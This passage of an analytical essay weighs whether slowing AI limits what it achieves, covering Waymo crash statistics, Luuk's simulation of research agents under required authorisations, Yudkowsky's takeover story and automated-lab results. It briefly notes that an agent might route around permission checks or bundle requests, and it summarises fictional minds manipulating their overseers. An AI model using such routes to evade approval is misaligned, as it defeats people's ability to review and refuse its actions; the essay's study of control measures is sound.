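A road speed limit keeps one driverless car from travelling faster than a human driver, but it doesn't keep the car from being safer. At 40 kilometres an hour, a 10-kilometre trip takes 15 minutes whoever drives. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

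Waymo counts all injury crashes involving its cars, whoever was at fault, from reports that companies must file with the federal government. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

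Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%. The comparison can't adjust for the time of day, and the human figures include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. They also include older cars, although this seems to matter little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars.

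Empty cars are a bigger problem for the comparison, because a driverless taxi often travels between trips with nobody inside to be hurt, while a human-driven car always has a driver. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless cars in reported crashes had no passengers. Among the more serious crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone. The figure was 44% when the driverless car was occupied and 66% for human-driven cars.

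If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion with every car occupied, it would be about 1.04 per million miles, 72% below the human rate. Also removing the adjustment for unreported crashes would reduce that gap to 59%. This check is rough because trips with passengers may take different routes from empty ones, but Waymo's advantage remains large.

An independent study gives similar results for injuries and a smaller advantage for crashes overall. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The road-safety institute judged which of Waymo's crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. It found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers. Reportable crashes were only 35% lower in San Francisco and were 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample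 was small. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate such rates for its competitors.

### The California freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo had already made corrections and restricted its service after earlier incidents, but its cars kept entering work zones.

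According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will last until Waymo fixes the problems. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the restriction was the company's second freeway halt in California that year.

Waymo says nobody was hurt at the construction site and its cars hit nothing, so the incident would not have counted as an injury crash. The 82% comparison also leaves out freeways. A car can have an excellent record on ordinary streets and still misread a situation that most human drivers would understand. Even a few such mistakes could be very serious if workers are standing behind the cones.

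A lower speed limit would not have kept the cars out of the closure, but it would have made a collision less severe. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car has about a seventh of the kinetic energy it has at 105. The incident also shows a risk of running many copies of one system, since cars with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake that the next human driver may notice.

### Judgement, attention and reaction speed

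Waymo's cars could be safer because they react faster, see in all directions at once, and never drive drunk or look away from the road. The construction closure makes it unlikely that they are safer because they understand every situation better than people do.

A driver with faster reactions can stop in a much shorter distance from the same speed. Suppose a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, and the car can slow by 7 metres a second every second. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to notice the child and start braking needs about 25 metres to stop, so the car hits the child at about 32 kilometres an hour. A driverless car that starts braking after 0.3 seconds stops in 12 metres. The human driver could stop in that distance only by travelling at about 22 kilometres an hour or less.

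The types of crash that Waymo avoids offer some evidence about the causes:

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Cars usually run off empty roads because the driver was going too fast, was drunk or wasn't paying attention. Preventing these crashes takes steady, careful driving more than quick reactions. Crashes at intersections are harder to interpret, because waiting for a safe gap, seeing a car approach from the side and braking quickly can all prevent them.

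Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and other drivers probably cause most of them. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Jang found no sign in how the cars were moving at impact that hard braking had made them more likely to be hit, though in principle it could.

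In other crashes, driverless cars were often standing still. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, 65% of driverless cars were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven cars. Some may have stopped quickly when they detected danger, while others may have been waiting in traffic. The crash reports don't show how common each was.

A comparison with alert, sober drivers would help to separate attention from the other advantages. Waymo uses a model of such a driver when it tests how well its cars avoid collisions. But it can't calculate a real crash rate for these drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road. Researchers could also add a human reaction delay to the driving software in simulation, as Wurman and colleagues did with their racing agent, and measure how many more crashes it has. On real roads, such a delay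 would make the cars more dangerous.

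## Slow experiments: how far delay limits a better researcher

A researcher who wants to know whether a drug works has to wait for cells to grow, animals to age or patients to recover. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei lists the speed of the outside world among the main limits on what intelligence can achieve. Many experiments also have to run in sequence, because each builds on the last. A major project such as curing cancer may therefore take a minimum amount of time, however intelligent the people or machines working on it.

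If nobody can speed up the tests, a better researcher's only advantage is choosing better ones. This is the strongest argument that limiting pace also limits achievement. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much a researcher gains by choosing better tests.

### Choosing the next test

In Luuk's model, an agent picks hypotheses from a pool and tests them one at a time. A share r of the pool is productive, which means that testing one of these hypotheses leads to an improvement. The agent's intelligence is a number, β, between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and finds a productive one with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

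π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

Each test takes the same time for every agent, and thinking takes no time at all.

If 5% of the hypotheses are productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds on 90.5% of its tests and one with β = 0.1 succeeds on 14.5%, so the better agent is about 6.2 times as fast. If half are productive, the success rates are 95% and 55%, and the better agent is only 1.7 times as fast. As the productive share r approaches zero, random picks almost never succeed and the ratio of the two speeds approaches 0.9/0.1, so in this model the better agent can never be more than nine times as fast, however hard the problem is.

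The simulation adds some of the structure of real research. It has 100 real hypotheses, and an agent can test some of them only after confirming others, much as a chemist has to make a compound before measuring its properties. In the harder scenarios, there are also nine useless hypotheses for every real one. Luuk ran six scenarios with agents at five levels of intelligence, from almost random (β = 0.0009) to perfect (β = 1), 100 times each. The table gives the average time that three of the agents took to make every improvement they could reach:

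| Scenario | Time per test | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | Advantage of 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no useless hypotheses | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8× |
| Most knowledge already available, three useless hypotheses per real one | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5× |
| Digital | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6× |
| Digital, with required authorisations | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8× |
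| Physical | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9× |
| Physical, with required authorisations | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5× |

Even the perfect agent needed 902 time units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Both figures amount to about nine tests, so the difference mostly follows from the assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long. If each test took a month, the perfect agent would need about nine months.

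But slower tests did not narrow the speed gap between the two ordinary agents. The better one was 8.9 times as fast as the other in the physical setting and 8.6 times as fast in the digital one. Slowing every test by the same factor gives people more time to watch an agent, but it doesn't help them keep up if their own tests are just as slow.

The advantage of 8.6 is larger than the 6.2 that the formula gives if about 5% of the hypotheses in the digital setting were productive, as Luuk estimates. That share is constant in the formula but falls in the simulation as agents use up the productive hypotheses. When one productive hypothesis remains among 900, the formula gives 8.9.

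Luuk uses the first two scenarios to argue against predictions that a superintelligent AI would quickly gain power by inventing new technology. Adding useless hypotheses raised the time needed by the agent with β = 0.1 from 22 units to 98, but the time needed by the agent with β = 0.9 only from 12 to 13. The better agent's advantage grew because the other agent wasted more time, not because the better agent got faster. In Luuk's view, anyone who predicts a sudden takeover through new physical technology has to explain how the agent could finish the necessary tests so quickly.

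### Why required authorisations cost the better agent more

In the scenarios with authorisations, Luuk requires the agent to get permission to test the ten hypotheses that have the most others depending on them. Waiting for permission raises the time for each of these tests from 1 unit to 20 in the digital setting and from 100 to 500 in the physical one.

In the digital setting, this made the better agent take 4.9 times as long and the regular agent, with β = 0.1, only 1.6 times as long. Luuk attributes the difference to the better agent leaving the expensive tests until last and then having nothing else to do. But an authorisation takes equally long whenever the agent asks for it, so the order of the tests can't be the main reason. The requirement added 41 time units for the better agent and 56 for the regular one, but the better agent slowed by a larger factor because it had needed far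 less time to begin with.

The same would happen in the insurance office. Suppose a project takes a clerk 20 days and the AI agent one day, and both need approvals that take three days in total. The clerk now finishes in 23 days and the agent in four, so the agent goes from 20 times as fast as the clerk to less than six times as fast. Doubling the length of every step instead would have kept the agent 20 times as fast. A few fixed waits at important steps therefore narrow the gap between agents and people more than a general slowdown does, and they interfere less with routine work.

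The simulation may overstate how well such waits work, because Luuk could see exactly which hypotheses depended on which, and nobody knows the equivalent for a general agent's work. A real agent might also find a route that needs no permission or combine several steps into one request. On the other hand, the simulated authorisations always come through after the wait, whereas a person who examines a request can refuse it, and that ability to refuse may matter more than the delay.

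The results also don't show that authorisations slow an agent more than limits on its intelligence would. In the physical setting, authorisations nearly doubled the better agent's time, but lowering its β to 0.1 would have multiplied that time by nine. Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence causes long delays in every scenario, but argues that stunting an AI makes it less useful and that nobody could reduce a system's intelligence quickly enough if it was rapidly improving itself.

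### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling of nine is the ratio of two numbers that Luuk chose. If people working on some problem had a β of 0.001, a better agent could be up to 900 times as fast. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, and it surely varies from problem to problem.

Amodei thinks a shortage of ingenuity often holds biology back more than slow experiments do. He cites CRISPR as evidence. Biologists have known since the 1980s that it is part of bacteria's immune system, but it took another 25 years for people to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, discoveries of this importance could come at least ten times as often.

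The small pool of hypotheses also limits how large an advantage the simulation can show. In the digital setting, the almost random agent took 814 time units, 77 times as long as the agent with β = 0.9. It could never have taken much longer, because it started with only about 990 untested hypotheses. Luuk cites an estimate of 10³³ possible drug-like molecules, and an agent searching that many at random would probably never finish.

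The minimum of about nine tests also depends on the assumption that every agent needs roughly the same number of successful tests. Luuk argues that the problem, not the agent, determines this number. That is true in the simulation, but only the agent found the 20-step route through the clerk's 100-step task. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the combination of earlier results into new ones. Either could provide a similar shortcut.

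Each test in the model also accepts or rejects only one hypothesis. Luuk argues that more informative tests would reduce the number needed by no more than a constant factor, but that isn't always true. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 substances kills a bacterium, and mixing it with the others does not weaken it. A researcher who tests them one by one needs about 500 tests on average. A researcher who tests half of them together in one dish learns which half contains the right one, and by repeating this can find it in ten tests. If each test takes a week, that is ten weeks instead of nearly ten years. With a million substances, 20 tests replace about 500,000, so the factor grows with the number of substances.

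Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's "strongest structural commitment". A new instrument might make every later test faster, though someone would first have to develop and check it. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that present AI systems rarely invent new experimental technologies, so the assumption of a fixed time suits them fairly well. Amodei expects more capable systems to invent such technologies and to find ways around many of the limits that slow them down at first.

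Running tests in parallel is another way to save time. Luuk rightly notes in an appendix that this produces more results without shortening the wait for any one of them. It also doesn't help when each test depends on the last, and it requires more equipment and permission. But it greatly helps an agent that chooses tests poorly. With r = 0.05, an agent with β = 0.1 that runs ten independent tests at once has a 79% chance that at least one succeeds, close to the 90.5% that an agent with β = 0.9 achieves with a single test. A laboratory with ten times the equipment can therefore make up for most of the difference in judgement. Limiting the number of tests removes this option and makes good judgement more valuable.

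Slow tests also limit overall progress less when agents can work in parallel. Amodei believes many, perhaps most, major biological discoveries are independent of one another. If so, the minimum time applies to each discovery separately, and a large group of agents could work on hundreds at once.

### Learning more from each observation

Luuk's agent learns about one hypothesis from each test. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that a much better mind would learn far more than people do from the same observation. He imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, one each second. Over about six weeks, people receive 4.2 million bits, which form a kind of picture of another universe. The next picture comes ten years later, and people use that time to work out theories of the other universe's physics. The third picture forces a major correction, and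 the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

The senders are not very bright and extremely slow. Three of their days last half a billion years for the people in the story, who use that time to learn the senders' psychology, talk their way onto the senders' internet and build machines in the senders' world. Delay doesn't protect the senders, because it gives the faster minds more time to think about each observation. Yudkowsky's point is that such minds can learn a great deal from a little information, whereas Vinge's prisoner might have run out of things to think about.

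Yudkowsky explains that one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. In theory, then, 20 bits are enough to pick one possibility out of a million, and 110 are enough to pick one molecule out of 10³³. Real experiments rarely come close to this efficiency, so a better researcher has a lot of room to improve on them.

Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. It might think of the theory that early, but it couldn't tell from the apple whether the theory was right. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity and Newton's theory disagree about a falling apple by roughly one part in a billion. An apple falls about two centimetres in the first three frames, so their predictions differ by less than the width of an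 atom. But better evidence may already exist. When Einstein published the theory in 1915, it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than 50 years.

Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to work out a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that discoveries made by reasoning became knowledge only after somebody confirmed them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, and detected it in 2012. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a related argument that there are important limits to how far an agent can improve its own predictions. The argument uses a Bayesian model, which treats reasoning as updating probabilities.

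Luuk's reply works better for scientific knowledge than for action. An agent can act on a prediction that nobody has confirmed if it is confident enough, or if failure would do it little harm. The designers of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima never tested a complete one beforehand because they were sure it would work, but they had years of smaller experiments to rely on. The people in Yudkowsky's story also depend on other people's experiments. Before they can build anything, they read the senders' physics papers and send orders to the senders' laboratories.

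The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many new tests an agent would need. If reasoning could replace seven of the nine tests in Luuk's physical setting, the perfect agent would finish in about 200 time units instead of 902. Even if reasoning could replace all nine, Luuk argues, the agent would still have to gain control of the equipment it needs, and required authorisations could slow that step.

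### Do automated laboratories need fewer tests?

Researchers have begun to use automated laboratories to measure how many fewer experiments are needed when the experiments are better chosen. In a "self-driving" laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. King traces the idea to two "robot scientists", Adam and Eve. Adam tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes and was the first machine to make new scientific discoveries this way. Eve searched for drugs.

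Most of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far, then chooses an experiment whose predicted result is either good or very uncertain. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 comparisons between methods of choosing experiments. The better method typically needed about a sixth as many experiments as the other, with savings ranging from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. But the other method was usually random choice, and only seven of the comparisons used new physical experiments.

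A few studies compared the software with people. In one, the software found the best temperature for a chemical process in 10 trials, while experts needed 13 or 14. Another used existing data on a reaction with ten adjustable variables and had 50 expert chemists choose up to 100 experiments each. Their yields were 15% higher than the software's over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the software was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments, the software had found the best possible conditions, which none of the chemists did.

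Adesiji and colleagues also found that the benefit of good choices peaks after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declines. Once a laboratory has tried most of the possibilities, the order in which it tried them hardly matters. A strict limit on the number of experiments therefore keeps a laboratory in the range where good choices help most.

Bayesian optimisation is a fairly simple procedure, so these results are weak evidence of what a more intelligent researcher could save. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, tested a more general system. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dyes with water, and the task was to match a target's absorption of light at three wavelengths. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose the mixtures in three runs and Bayesian optimisation chose them in three others. Claude received only the numbers, with no indication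 that they described colours.

Claude matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation took 21 and 34 for the first two and did not match the third within 48. Part of its disadvantage came from starting with 12 random mixtures, whereas Claude started with an equal mixture of the four liquids and then tried each one alone. Six runs of one simple task are too few to show how large the difference usually is.

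Claude took 19 seconds on average to choose a mixture, and the robot took about four and a half minutes to make and measure it. Thinking a thousand times faster would have shortened each round by less than 7%, whereas Claude's better choices cut the number of rounds on the first target by more than half. Claude would have spent more than half its time thinking only if a limit had slowed its thinking to less than about a fourteenth of its normal speed.

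The experiment also reached a point where more thinking stopped helping. After Claude concluded that the remaining error was random measurement noise, it ran simulations on the third target to look for a small improvement, but they did not reduce the error. On the second target, the two methods found mixtures that looked different to the eye but absorbed similar amounts of light at the three wavelengths. Only further measurements could have shown which was closer to the target's actual colour.

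A model's prior knowledge can replace some experiments. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) attributes language models' lead over older methods to such knowledge. *Training-Free Active Learning Framework in Materials Science with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model consistently found the best candidates in fewer rounds than traditional methods on four existing materials datasets. If the model had been trained on some of those data, it would save fewer rounds on a new problem.

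An intelligent agent can also skip tests that it recognises won't work. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent adjusting a mixture to change how droplets spread on a surface. The agent found and corrected a measurement fault during the run and reduced the droplets' contact angle to 67.8 degrees, against a target of 65. It then correctly concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach the target and recommended changing the formula. Luuk's agents, by contrast, can only work through the hypotheses they are given.

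The best-known recent result came from running many more experiments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 and an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks cut the cost of making a protein without living cells by 40% and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27%. According to R&D World, this took 36,000 experiments over six months, or about 200 a day.

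OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* estimates that a human team might complete dozens of reactions in the time an automated laboratory completes thousands. At about a hundredth of the laboratory's speed, the programme's 36,000 experiments would have taken 50 years, so limiting it to a human team's pace would have made it impractical. GPT-5 might have managed with far fewer experiments if necessary, but with 200 results arriving every day, it had little reason to be selective.
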